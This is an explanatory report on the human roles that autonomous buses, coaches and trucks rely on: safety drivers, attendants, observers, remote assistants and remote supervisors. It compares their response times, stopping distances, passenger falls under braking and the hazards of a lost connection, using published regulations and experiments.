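# Human Drivers and Remote Operators for Autonomous Buses, Coaches and Trucks

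## The human roles in a driverless bus or truck

An autonomous bus, coach or truck is a heavy road vehicle driven by software. Cameras, radar and laser sensors detect the road and what is on it, a computer plans a path, and actuators steer and brake. These vehicles are entering ordinary service, some with a trained person aboard and others with only a remote operator on call, who can connect to the vehicle from a control room over a wireless network. Companies, drivers' organisations and regulators disagree about which of these people a driverless vehicle needs. Much of the disagreement is about response time, because some accidents are over within seconds of their first visible sign, and it is far from clear that a remote operator can do anything about them.

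### What the automation does

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers buses and trucks as well as cars, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. This task includes steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road, classifying and responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. It does not include choosing the destination or the timetable.

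SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a human drives with help. At Level 3, the human may stop watching the road but must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system drives and reaches a safe stop by itself, but only under the conditions its makers designed it for. A Level 5 system would not have that restriction. Driverless buses and trucks are Level 4 vehicles.

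Each driverless system is built for particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day, which the standards call its "operational design domain". Companies widen these conditions in stages. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, runs driverless trucks on 10 routes across the southern United States. Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that the company used its safety case, a structured body of evidence, to validate night driving and then new routes to El Paso, Phoenix and Laredo.

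When the ADS reaches the edge of those conditions, or a component fails, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic action that brings the vehicle to a stable stop. The ADS does this when it cannot safely go on driving, so braking to avoid a child in the road, which is part of ordinary driving, does not count. For a truck on a freeway, the manoeuvre usually means pulling off, and someone then has to deal with a stationary vehicle weighing about forty tonnes.

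### People aboard

A safety driver sits at the controls, sees the road through the windscreen and mirrors, feels the vehicle move, and can steer or brake at any moment. The safety driver must notice, without being prompted, that the automation is about to make a mistake and act at once. Under European type-approval law, a "dual mode" vehicle, which has both a driver's seat and a fully automated mode, may switch modes only at a standstill. On that wording, a person in the driver's seat of an approved dual mode vehicle cannot take over while it is moving, and so is not a safety driver while the automated mode is on.

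An attendant looks after passengers and has no duty to drive. The European Commission calls this person an "on-board operator" and permits a short list of commands: switching the ADS on or off, requesting a minimal risk manoeuvre, changing the itinerary or the stops, and confirming a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed while the vehicle stands still. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may also have the ADS move the vehicle to a better spot at no more than 6 km/h. An attendant sees the cabin well and the road more or less as a passenger does. Only the request for a minimal risk manoeuvre could be urgent, and the ADS carries out that manoeuvre itself.

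On small shuttles, an attendant may have part of a safety driver's job but rather poor tools for it. *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation* (Martelaro, Fox and colleagues, 2022), a policy brief from Carnegie Mellon University, described low-speed vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals whose attendants could take control with a joystick in an emergency.

The observer, who rides in the cab of a driverless truck but takes no part in driving it, is a newer role. In 2025 the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because the base vehicle contained prototype parts. In *Updating our driverless operations*, Aurora agreed to move its observer from the back seat to the front, but said the ADS would still do all the driving, including any pulling over. An Aurora spokesperson told Lockridge that observers "could be in any seat". They see what a driver sees, do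 not control the truck while it drives itself, and can help if it breaks down. A passing motorist who sees a person behind the wheel therefore cannot tell whether that person is there to prevent a crash.

Aurora's newest trucks, launched in July 2026, run with nobody in the front, although a roadside-assistance worker may ride in the rear seat on some trips. However, according to FreightWaves' trade report *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*, Paccar and Volvo had not fully approved operation without an observer.

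### People in a control room

Researchers, standards bodies and companies use different words for the same remote job, and some words refer to more than one job. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to sort out these terms. It divides the work of an ADS into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning what to do, and acting through the steering, throttle and brakes. If the human's input enters at the acting stage, the human is driving remotely. If it enters only at the sensing or planning stage, the human is giving remote assistance and the ADS is still driving.

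Whether an operator is driving remotely or assisting depends on how the software uses the operator's input, not on whether the desk has a steering wheel. Shi and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that has stopped for a dark patch which may be a shadow or an obstacle. An operator with a steering wheel could steer straight on to show that the patch is harmless. If the software treats that movement as information about the patch and does its own steering, the operator is assisting.

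A remote driver controls the steering and brakes in real time, is responsible for avoiding collisions, and has to react as fast as any driver, but sees delayed camera pictures and feels nothing of the vehicle's motion. Remote driving can last a whole trip, or only until the vehicle is past a spot the ADS could not handle. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, seven American companies answered the senator's questions, and only Tesla reported remote driving, for cars at up to 10 miles per hour.

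A remote assistant usually steps in after the vehicle sends a request. The assistant sees camera views, perhaps with the objects the software has detected, and replies with a fact, an approval or a suggested path. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, states that assistants for Aurora's trucks cannot steer or brake, that the ADS follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so, and that an unanswered request ends in a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. In such a design, the assistant does not have to answer within a second or two. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies, though Aurora supplied no figure. The assistant also needs time to read the scene.

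Shi and colleagues point out that if the assistant tells the vehicle an area is drivable although the ADS has detected an object there, the vehicle may leave its operating conditions, and the ADS can then no longer avoid collisions reliably. They conclude that the assistant must watch continuously until the vehicle is back within those conditions, which temporarily makes an advisory role close to a supervisory one.

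Remote supervision means watching one or more vehicles from a control room with the power to intervene. The supervisor has live pictures and status data, but the only control may be a stop button. Like a safety driver, the supervisor has to notice problems without being prompted and respond immediately. In a 2025 tutorial reported by Future Transport News, Siddartha Khastgir and Soyeon Kim of the University of Warwick warned that people who watch several feeds for long periods are particularly prone to lapses of attention. German law requires a "technical supervisor" for Level 4 vehicles, but despite the title, this person is a remote assistant in the terms used above, because they need not watch the vehicles continuously.

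### Who has to notice the problem

Philip Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, argues that "driver or assistant?" is the wrong question to begin with. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, proposes six roles, each with an on-site and a remote version:

- An operator performs at least one continuous part of the control, such as steering.
- A supervisor watches the automation and intervenes when necessary.
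- A decider answers a specific question or approves a plan when the system sends a request.
- A responder deals with open-ended trouble, such as a stuck vehicle or the scene of a crash.
- Standby staff stay alert and available to take up another role.
- A maintainer inspects, repairs, charges and calibrates the vehicle.

A supervisor has to notice problems, whereas a decider waits for the automation to notice them and send a request. The difference between a decider and a responder is how open the question is. A decider might be asked "Is it safe to drive over this object?" and a responder "What now?" The roles described earlier fit this scheme fairly well, with some overlap.

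| Role | Nearest category | Who must notice trouble on the road | When the person must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | On-site supervisor | The safety driver | At once, unprompted |
| Attendant | On-site responder, sometimes decider | The ADS | Mostly after the vehicle has stopped |
| Observer | On-site standby | The ADS | After a breakdown |
| Remote driver | Remote operator | The remote driver | Continuously |
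| Remote assistant | Remote decider or responder | Usually the ADS | After a request |
| Remote supervisor | Remote supervisor | The remote supervisor | At once, unprompted |

In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants*, a short post of April 2026, Koopman disputes the industry's position that remote assistants have no safety responsibility because the ADS remains in charge. Koopman accepts that companies are unlikely to have overseas staff steering robotaxis on American streets, but argues that an assistant who decides whether a traffic light is red is doing part of the driving. The European definition supports this, since it counts classifying objects and events as part of the driving task. Koopman also argues that the assistant affects safety if their answer changes what the vehicle does, and that there was no reason to ask them if it doesn't.

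*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, in which a remote assistant for a Waymo robotaxi was asked whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered incorrectly, and the robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus with its stop sign out. When the seven companies answered the senator in the following weeks and months, all of them, including Waymo, gave assurances that their ADS would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case weakens that assurance because the ADS had already followed such advice.

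### Fast incidents and stoppages

In a fast incident, the outcome is decided within a few seconds of the first visible sign. In Las Vegas in 2017, a truck backed at low speed into a small automated shuttle that had stopped for it. The shuttle's attendant had driven 40-foot buses for three years and had trained with the manufacturer. The attendant saw the truck coming and pressed the emergency button but, according to Martelaro and colleagues, switching to manual mode would have taken too long to move the shuttle out of the way. The operating company said afterwards that nobody had intended manual mode for emergencies.

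A stoppage is a situation in which the vehicle has come to rest and needs a decision or physical help to go on. When a truck stops on a highway shoulder, for example, US rules require the driver to set out warning triangles around it, which no remote operator can do. In October 2026, Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reported that the federal regulator had allowed Level 4 trucks to use warning beacons mounted on the cab instead, over the objections of owner-drivers and truck safety groups. Because the vehicle is already stationary, a half-second delay on the video link hardly matters, but it does matter whether somebody can judge the scene properly and how long physical help takes to arrive.

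European law makes a similar distinction within the driving task. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) separates "operational" functions, which include immediate action to avoid a crash, from "tactical" ones, such as deciding whether to overtake. A remote assistant works at the tactical level.

A driverless vehicle can still kill someone after it has stopped. After a collision, a person may be lying under it where its sensors cannot detect them, and Koopman notes that a responder may have to review the events before the crash to find out. Ordering the vehicle to move while someone is under it would be worse than giving no order.

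### Four questions in one dispute

The case for keeping a person aboard is based on the work that buses and trucks do. Martelaro and colleagues argue that buses are large, run close to pedestrians and carry people who need help. They also cite a federal hazard analysis in which a skilled operator offset many of the risks of automation, but that analysis covered only Levels 0 to 2, where a human is still driving.

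Opponents of onboard safety drivers start with cost. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a safety driver requires one worker per vehicle, whereas remote staff might cover several. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for roughly 3,000 cars, or some 43 cars each, according to KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. Futurism's *Hands and Guilt Free* notes that a truck with no one on board is also not subject to the 11-hour daily driving limit for human drivers in the United States.

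These arguments largely address different issues, because "does it need a person?" combines four questions for which the evidence supports different answers. One is who prevents collisions. In a fast incident, only the ADS or a person with immediate control and a duty to watch can do much, which rules out the observer and, nearly always, the remote assistant. Another is who recovers the vehicle after a failure. A remote assistant may resolve confusion over a road closure in a minute, but a burst tyre needs somebody on the spot.

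Removing the driver also leaves open who will look after the passengers or the load. Looking after passengers is a large part of a bus driver's work, and better driving software does not do it.

The last question, who is accountable, can remain unanswered even when the other three have good answers. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman warns that a vehicle could cause harm for which neither its designer nor its operator is held accountable. Blaming the computer does not help, because a computer is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care. Koopman also opposes automatically blaming the nearest human, because it is unjust to scapegoat someone whom a company has put in a position where a mistake is bound to happen eventually.

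## How many seconds a sudden hazard leaves, and what happens if the connection fails

A bus or truck keeps moving while a person or a computer works out that it should stop. In a fast incident, the distance it covers in that time often determines whether it hits anything, and simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of who could have stopped it. Researchers have measured some of the delays in this calculation, but others depend so much on how a company runs its control room that any worked example has to use assumed values.

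### From the camera to the brakes

A driver in the cab sees the hazard, recognises it, decides what to do and presses the pedal, and the brakes take hold. A remote operator does the same things, but only after the picture has passed through a camera, a computer that compresses it, a wireless network, a second computer that unpacks it, and a screen. The operator's command must then travel back over the network before the vehicle can act on it.

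Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, timed the technical parts of this chain on a research car in Luxembourg City. They put motion sensors on the car's and the operator's steering wheels, a small light in front of the car's camera, and a light sensor on the operator's screen. The equipment took about 500 milliseconds in total, not counting the operator's thinking time.

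| Part of the chain | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Camera | about 120 ms |
| Preparing the picture for sending | 39 ms |
| Network, car to operator | 15 ms |
| Unpacking and displaying the picture | 19 ms |
| Reading the operator's steering wheel and processing the command | 25 ms |
| Network, operator to car | 10 ms |
| Moving the car's steering | about 270 ms |

The network accounts for only 25 ms of the total, so a faster one would hardly have helped this car. The median total was 498 ms on 5G and 516 ms on 4G. Test conditions were favourable, because the car stood still in a car park and the operator sat in a building nearby. The test also involved steering rather than braking, and the team estimated the camera and steering delays by subtracting everything else from the total. A year earlier, *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*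 (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) reported a delay of more than 750 ms between the operator's steering wheel and the car's, against about 310 ms in the newer test. The researchers attribute the difference to their old sensor, which registered a movement only when a magnet on the wheel passed it.

Networks are less dependable when the vehicle is moving. For *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), Cauchi, Solida and colleagues drove laps of a test district in Modena, Italy, at about 30 km/h, sending the same video over 5G and over a short-range radio link to roadside units. The roadside link was usually faster where it had coverage, but it dropped out between units. The 5G link covered the route more evenly but also had gaps. Cauchi and colleagues report that developers of remote driving typically aim for a total delay of 100 to 150 ms. The Luxembourg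 car's delay was more than three times that.

The human takes longer to respond than any of the equipment. The Georgia Department of Driver Services' manual for commercial drivers in that US state allows an alert driver 1¾ seconds to perceive a hazard and another ¾ to 1 second to reach the brake (*2.6 Controlling Speed*). *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) cites a somewhat shorter figure of 2 seconds, which an American study of rear-end crashes used for the great majority of drivers. It also cites a 2.5-second allowance from the association of US state highway officials.

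Most large trucks and buses then add a delay that cars do not have, because they brake with compressed air, which takes time to flow through the lines. Georgia DDS's *5.4 Using Air Brakes* puts this lag at half a second or more, although the 32 feet it gives for the distance travelled during the lag at 55 mph works out to 0.4 seconds. The *Air Brake Manual* from SGI, Saskatchewan's public insurer, also gives 0.4 seconds.

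The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) treats the lag more precisely in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2011), which gives the stopping distance as S = ½·v·r + v²/(2a) − a·r²/24. Here v is the initial speed, a is the steady deceleration once the brakes are fully on, and r is the time the air pressure takes to rise, which NHTSA sets at 0.45 seconds. The brakes work partly while the pressure rises, so the vehicle in effect loses only about half of that time. The drivers' manuals are therefore slightly pessimistic in counting the full 0.4 seconds as lost.

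### A worked example

For a comparison between drivers, a simpler formula is enough:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The distance d, in metres, runs from where the hazard first becomes visible to where the vehicle stops. The speed v is in metres per second, t is the total delay in seconds before the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The vehicle travels vt before braking and v²/(2a) while braking, so doubling the speed doubles the first distance and quadruples the second.

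US law gives a reasonable value for the deceleration, *a*. Under NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2009), most loaded truck tractors must stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 m), and buses with air brakes within 280 feet (85 m). By NHTSA's formula, those limits correspond to about 5.1 m/s² for the tractor and 4.5 m/s² for the bus. At a rounded 5 m/s², a loaded truck travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) needs 84 metres of braking. At 4.5 m/s², a city bus travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs just over 21 metres.

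The delays in the example are based partly on the measurements above and partly on assumptions. An alert driver takes 2 seconds to react, and the air brakes add 0.4 seconds whether the driver is on board or remote. For a remote operator, the network adds another 0.3 seconds (150 ms each way), and the cameras, computers and screens add 0.2 seconds. The network delay is much higher than the one from Luxembourg but is within the range that American operators of driverless vehicles report.

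Three values are assumptions. The ADS takes half a second to detect the hazard and order braking. A safety driver who has been passively watching takes one second longer than an alert driver. An operator who is not yet watching takes five extra seconds to answer the call and make sense of the pictures, which is probably generous. Later sections give measured times for people who supervise automation.

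| Who brakes | Delay before the brakes take hold | Truck at 65 mph stops in | Bus at 50 km/h stops in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | 0.9 s | 110 m | 34 m |
| Alert driver aboard | 2.4 s | 154 m | 55 m |
| Remote operator already watching | 2.9 s | 168 m | 62 m |
| Safety driver who has been passively watching | 3.4 s | 183 m | 69 m |
| Remote operator who must first be called | 7.9 s | 313 m | 131 m |

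The example is hypothetical, because most fleets do not ask remote staff to brake. The table shows what would happen if a company relied on remote staff to prevent a collision.

Rearranging the formula gives the time that a hazard leaves. If a stationary obstacle comes into view D metres ahead, the brakes must take hold within (D − v²/(2a))/v seconds. That is 1.2 seconds for the truck with an obstacle at 120 metres, and 1.3 seconds for the bus with a pedestrian at 40 metres. The air brakes use up 0.4 seconds in each case, so whoever is in charge has less than a second to notice and decide. If the obstacle appears within 84 metres of the truck or 21 metres of the bus, braking cannot prevent the collision, and only steering round the obstacle might.

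Braking too late to stop still lowers the speed of the impact. If the obstacle is 120 metres away, the ADS stops the truck 10 metres short of it. An alert driver hits it at about 41 mph, the watching remote operator at 49 mph and the passive safety driver at 56 mph. The operator who must first be called has not started braking when the truck reaches the obstacle 4.1 seconds later, still at 65 mph.

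### Attention costs more than the network

At 150 ms each way, the truck travels 8.7 metres and the bus 4.2 metres during the network delay alone. With the pedestrian at 40 metres, an alert driver would have slowed the bus to about 42 km/h by the time it hit, but the watching remote operator's command would take effect just too late to slow it at all.

Lost attention usually adds more delay than the connection does, however. The truck travels 29 metres in each second of inattention, and the bus 14. Anyone who needs more than 0.3 seconds to return their mind to the road loses more time than the network takes, and anyone who needs more than half a second loses more than the whole remote link takes. Calling in an operator who was doing something else would take five seconds even on a generous assumption, and the truck would travel 145 metres in that time. Cutting the network delay to zero would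 save less than 9 metres.

On these figures, a safety driver aboard has a half-second advantage over an equally attentive remote operator, which shortens the stopping distance by about 15 metres for the truck and 7 for the bus. The safety driver also sees and feels more of what is going on. A safety driver whose mind has wandered loses a second, and a fully alert remote operator would then stop the truck about 15 metres sooner. But people who watch screens for hours also lose concentration, and if the remote operator loses the same second, the truck takes 197 metres to stop.

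The short distance for the ADS applies only if the software recognises the hazard. If it mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, its quick reactions do not help. Safety drivers are there for such failures, and one who needs 183 metres is far better than none. The arithmetic suggests, though, that a safety driver will prevent harm mainly when the mistake develops over several seconds, such as a slow drift towards a barrier, and much less often when somebody steps out from behind a parked van.

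### Weight, long braking distances and jackknifing

Mass affects both braking and who gets hurt in a crash, although it does not appear in the stopping formula. Brakes have to turn the vehicle's kinetic energy into heat, and a 40-tonne truck has about 27 times as much of it as a 1.5-tonne car at the same speed. Trucks also decelerate less. At 6.5 m/s², the emergency deceleration that Brettin and colleagues take from earlier work, a car travelling at 65 mph would need about 65 metres of braking, compared with 84 for the truck. According to NHTSA, 4,995 people died in US crashes involving large trucks in 2006, and three-quarters of them were in another vehicle.

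The legal limits are based on stopping distances that NHTSA measures in good conditions, with sound brakes on a high-grip surface. NHTSA tests tractors with an unbraked trailer to isolate the tractor's own brakes, so a real truck with brakes on every axle will behave differently. If a wet road allowed a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the braking distance of the truck in the example would be 140 metres instead of 84. After a single failure in the brake system, the rule allows a tractor 720 feet (219 m) to stop from 60 mph, nearly three times the normal limit.

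Hard braking can also make a truck with a trailer lose control. A tyre has limited grip, and a locked wheel has almost none left to keep the vehicle in line. If the tractor's rear wheels lock, the trailer can push the tractor round until the two fold together, which is called jackknifing. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Stopping Distance Requirements* explains that the agency required antilock brakes on heavy vehicles in the 1990s to prevent loss of control under braking. These brakes release and reapply the pressure to keep the wheels turning. They reduce the danger, but they cannot create grip on an icy bend, and braking hard while swerving needs a lot of grip. A remote operator's emergency button, or a program that simply brakes as hard as it can, is therefore riskier on an articulated truck than on a car.

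### Standing passengers

Passengers on a city bus may limit how hard it can brake more than the brakes do. *Human Response to Longitudinal Perturbations of Standing Passengers on Public Transport* (Krašna, Keller and colleagues, 2021) tested 24 healthy volunteers, with an average age of 34, on a moving platform that reproduced the braking and acceleration of a bus. The volunteers stood with nothing to hold on to and wore a safety harness.

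Even in mild braking, with the deceleration building up over about four seconds to 1.0 m/s², 57% of the volunteers had to take at least one step when they stood like passengers facing the rear of a bus, and 96% when they stood like passengers facing forwards. At 2.5 m/s², every volunteer who took the test had to step. The results were most severe when the test imitated a bus pulling away at 3.0 m/s². The harness then caught 75% of the volunteers in one direction and 88% in the other. When the acceleration was half as strong but just as abrupt, the harness caught 21%.

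Krašna and colleagues think their results support the limits of 1.0 to 1.8 m/s² that earlier researchers recommended for public transport. *Identifying and Characterizing Types of Balance Recovery Strategies Among Females and Males* cites a recommended ceiling of 2.0 m/s² for people who walk through a bus using the handrails. Krašna and colleagues report normal bus braking of 1.2 to 3.0 m/s², so ordinary services sometimes exceed these limits. Handrails help a great deal, and many passengers sit or hold on. However, the volunteers were young and fit compared with typical bus passengers, and six skipped the harsher tests for safety reasons.

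Emergency braking is well above all of these limits. In *Study of the Emergency Braking Test with an Autonomous Bus*, researchers programmed a driverless bus to brake at 4 m/s² with unrestrained volunteers aboard. They chose that value because it was the mildest used in earlier tests, in which the volunteers had worn restraints. The US stopping-distance rule implies a deceleration of about 4.5 m/s².

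A bus travelling at 50 km/h needs 64 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 1.5 m/s², three times as far as in an emergency stop. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the bus has to brake hard, and some of the standing passengers will probably fall. Braking hard is the right choice in that case, but the risk of falls makes false alarms dangerous. Braking hard for a plastic bag, which would annoy the passengers in a car, may put somebody on a bus in hospital.

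Delay makes this conflict worse, because a late reaction leaves less room for gentle braking. Suppose the bus has to stop for an obstacle 60 metres ahead. The ADS in the example could stop it by braking at about 2.0 m/s², which is the limit for people using handrails. An alert driver would need 3.6 m/s². The watching remote operator would need 4.9 m/s², which is more than the bus can achieve. An extra second or two of delay may injure people on board even when the bus stops in time.

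### When the connection fails

If a remote driver's connection fails, the vehicle is left without a driver. If a remote assistant's connection fails while the ADS is driving within its operating conditions, the ADS loses a source of advice but can carry on or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

A remotely driven vehicle also needs a rule for distinguishing a lost connection from a brief interruption. Every second it waits, a truck at 65 mph travels another 29 metres with nobody in control, but a vehicle that reacts to every short gap will keep stopping unnecessarily. The simplest response to a lost connection is to brake in a straight line, which designers of remote driving systems often choose.

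Brettin and colleagues studied how this response affects the traffic behind. They took about 186,000 moments from drone recordings of a straight city street, each with a car or van following another vehicle, and used them as starting points for simulations. In each run, the vehicle in front lost its connection and braked at once. The follower braked after a set reaction time, at no more than 3.41 m/s². One model of the follower braked steadily at that rate and the other adjusted its braking to the gap. The ranges below give the results for both.

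| Follower's reaction time | Collisions if the front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions if it brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

If two vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the follower avoids a collision only if the gap is at least its speed multiplied by its reaction time. At 50 km/h with a 2-second reaction time, that is 28 metres, and many drivers in town leave much less. They usually avoid a collision because the car in front rarely brakes hard without a visible reason, such as a red light or a child at the kerb. When a vehicle brakes hard because it has lost its radio link, the drivers behind it can't see the reason.

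Brettin and colleagues stress that the percentages are shares of simulated starting points and do not predict how often real crashes would happen. The study does not account for how often links fail or how often another vehicle is close behind when they do. Many of the starting points also come from successive frames of the same two vehicles. Real following vehicles can brake harder than the simulated ones, and newer cars may brake automatically. But even with both vehicles braking at 6.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 1 second, the collision rate was still about 10%. The study is convincing evidence that the hazard is real, but it gives little indication of how large the hazard is.

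The simulated following vehicles were only cars and vans, but Brettin and colleagues also discuss a truck behind a remotely driven car, whose greater mass makes serious injury more likely. Braking at 3.41 m/s² is also harder than ordinary bus braking, so standing passengers on a remotely driven bus could fall even if no vehicle hit it from behind.

Gentler braking protects the vehicle behind, but the braking vehicle rolls further without a driver and may leave its lane or hit something ahead. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed a "free corridor" as a remedy. The operator's screen shows the path the vehicle would follow if the link failed, and the operator must drive so that this path always stays clear. Brettin and colleagues point out that a long corridor forces the operator to drive very slowly, while a short one requires almost full braking, which again risks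 a collision from behind. The corridor also does not protect a person who steps into it after the link has failed.

### Remote operation only where the vehicle can save itself

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for where remote operation should be allowed. It begins with a common plan in which a self-driving vehicle reaches a construction site outside its operating conditions, a remote operator guides it through, and the ADS takes over again on the other side. What happens if the connection fails halfway through?

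If the connection fails, the usual backup is for the ADS to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. But this vehicle called for help because its ADS was not designed for construction sites, so there is no good reason to trust the same ADS with an emergency manoeuvre among the cones and workers.

Brettin and colleagues conclude that remote operation should take place only where the vehicle can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, without a connection. A separate on-board system built only for this purpose could provide that ability outside the ADS's operating conditions. In their example, the ADS can drive on a highway only in dry weather. If the separate system can stop the vehicle safely in rain, a remote operator may drive it in rain. If neither system can handle snow, the vehicle should not operate when snow is likely, however good the mobile network is. The rule would apply to remote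 assistance as well as remote driving.

This rule is attractive because nobody has to prove that the network will never fail, which is close to impossible because the vehicle's maker does not control the masts or how many other people use them. A failure would cause a delay instead of a danger. However, the rule is hard to meet. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a system able to stop safely without any human backup is itself a Level 4 system, and companies often turn to remote operation because Level 4 is so hard to build. One of the four authors works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars. Vay would benefit from not having to guarantee the network, but would have to build the onboard system.

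The argument is strongest when a human steers the vehicle or plots its path through a place the ADS cannot interpret, and weaker when the ADS only needs a question answered. A vehicle that has stopped for help identifying what may be a shadow can stay where it is if the link fails. Brettin and colleagues accept that the boundary may vary from case to case and allow for exceptions, such as moving a passenger out of immediate danger.

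### When stopping is unsafe

A stationary vehicle is not always reasonably safe, although this report has treated it as such so far. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of exceptions. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several self-driving cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. After a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it out of the way by hand.

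None of these vehicles hit anything, and by the usual definition each had reached a minimal risk condition. Tandon and colleagues argue that this definition is too narrow because it covers the risk that the vehicle will be in a collision but not the risk to people it blocks or forces to swerve. They want vehicles to recognise police officers and their gestures, stop where they leave lanes and ramps free, and accept guidance from a remote human when the software cannot handle a situation. Remote guidance needs a working connection, so it cannot help a vehicle that stopped because its connection failed.

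The collection does not count the stops that caused no trouble, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Almost all the cases involve cars, and the problem would probably be worse with heavy vehicles. An articulated truck stopped across two lanes is much harder to drive around than a robotaxi, and a police officer who can move a car may not know how to release the brakes of a forty-tonne truck. A bus that stops in a tunnel or on a level crossing also has dozens of people aboard, who may need someone to tell them whether to stay seated or get out.

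## Experiments on remote operators

The stopping distances in the worked example depend partly on guesses about how quickly a remote operator responds. Researchers have measured some response times, and have also tested how well people steer using delayed video and how many vehicles they can watch at once. Most of the experiments used simulated cars and young volunteers who had never worked as remote operators, although a team in Newcastle used a real heavy truck.

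### Where the 300-millisecond figure comes from

Discussions of remote driving often treat 300 milliseconds as the delay at which it becomes unsafe. The figure comes from a simulator experiment that a team in Ingolstadt, Germany, first published in 2019 and that Neumeier (2023) reprints in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios*.

Twenty-eight licensed drivers, about 27 years old on average, sat in front of three screens with a steering wheel and pedals. None had driven remotely before. Each drove a winding road, drove a slalom between cones and parked, with an added delay of 0, 150 or 300 ms each way (0, 300 or 600 ms round trip). The simulator's equipment added another 66 ms. The weather was sunny and there was no other traffic.

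| Median result | No added delay | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winding road: speed | 38 km/h | 35 km/h | 31 km/h |
| Winding road: sideways wandering (standard deviation) | 0.96 m | 1.07 m | 1.30 m |
| Winding road: braking | 1.5 m/s² | 5.8 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² |
| Slalom: speed | 20 km/h | 18 km/h | 15 km/h |
| Slalom: sideways wandering (standard deviation) | 1.07 m | 1.27 m | 1.41 m |
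| Parking: speed | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |

With a 600 ms delay, drivers wandered significantly more on both the winding road and the slalom. With a 300 ms delay, the increase was not statistically significant, but drivers drove the slalom more slowly and turned the wheels further, and they braked much harder on the winding road. Delay had no measurable effect on parking.

The braking result may matter most for buses. Drivers varied widely, but the median of 5.8 m/s² is almost three times the recommended ceiling for passengers using handrails. The drivers were on an empty road, so they were not braking for an emergency.

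The paper concludes that a delay of about 300 ms already made driving worse, but suggests in its discussion that trained operators could probably cope with delays below 300 ms. Each statement fits part of the data. The study had only 28 drivers, and its statistical test was strict because the team made many comparisons, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The experiment cannot establish 300 ms as a safety limit, because that was just the smaller of the two constant delays the team tested. A threshold could lie below it or anywhere between 300 and 600 ms. The highest median speed was 53 km/h, on a longer road where the delay varied during the drive. Nobody drove a truck or a bus or had to react to a sudden hazard.

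Drivers found the delay tiring. Their median overall workload score rose from 4.5 without added delay to 7.5 at 300 ms and 13 at 600 ms. By the end of the session, their median confidence that they could remotely drive a vehicle with passengers aboard had dropped from 2 to 0.5 on a five-point scale starting at zero.

In the letters that prompted seven American companies to describe their remote operations, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited the slalom experiment's figure as evidence that a delay "as small as 300 milliseconds" can reduce driving performance. The office did not mention that this was a round-trip delay. The experiment also tested continuous steering, in which each correction depends on the result of the last one, whereas the letters concern remote assistants who, by the office's own account, do not steer or brake. An assistant's advice can still be out of date when it arrives,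 as the office argues.

### Steering by an old picture

Delay harms steering because the remote driver sees the vehicle where it was a moment ago. The driver corrects an error that has since changed, the correction takes effect after a further delay, and the vehicle overshoots. The driver then corrects the overshoot, again too late, and the vehicle can begin to weave.

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, show how abruptly network delay can degrade remote driving. In their experiment, a computer program took the place of the human driver. It received video from a simulated car, found the lane markings and sent back steering commands, aiming for a steady 30 km/h. The researchers added delay to the video, and at two settings also to the commands, and made 30 runs at each setting.

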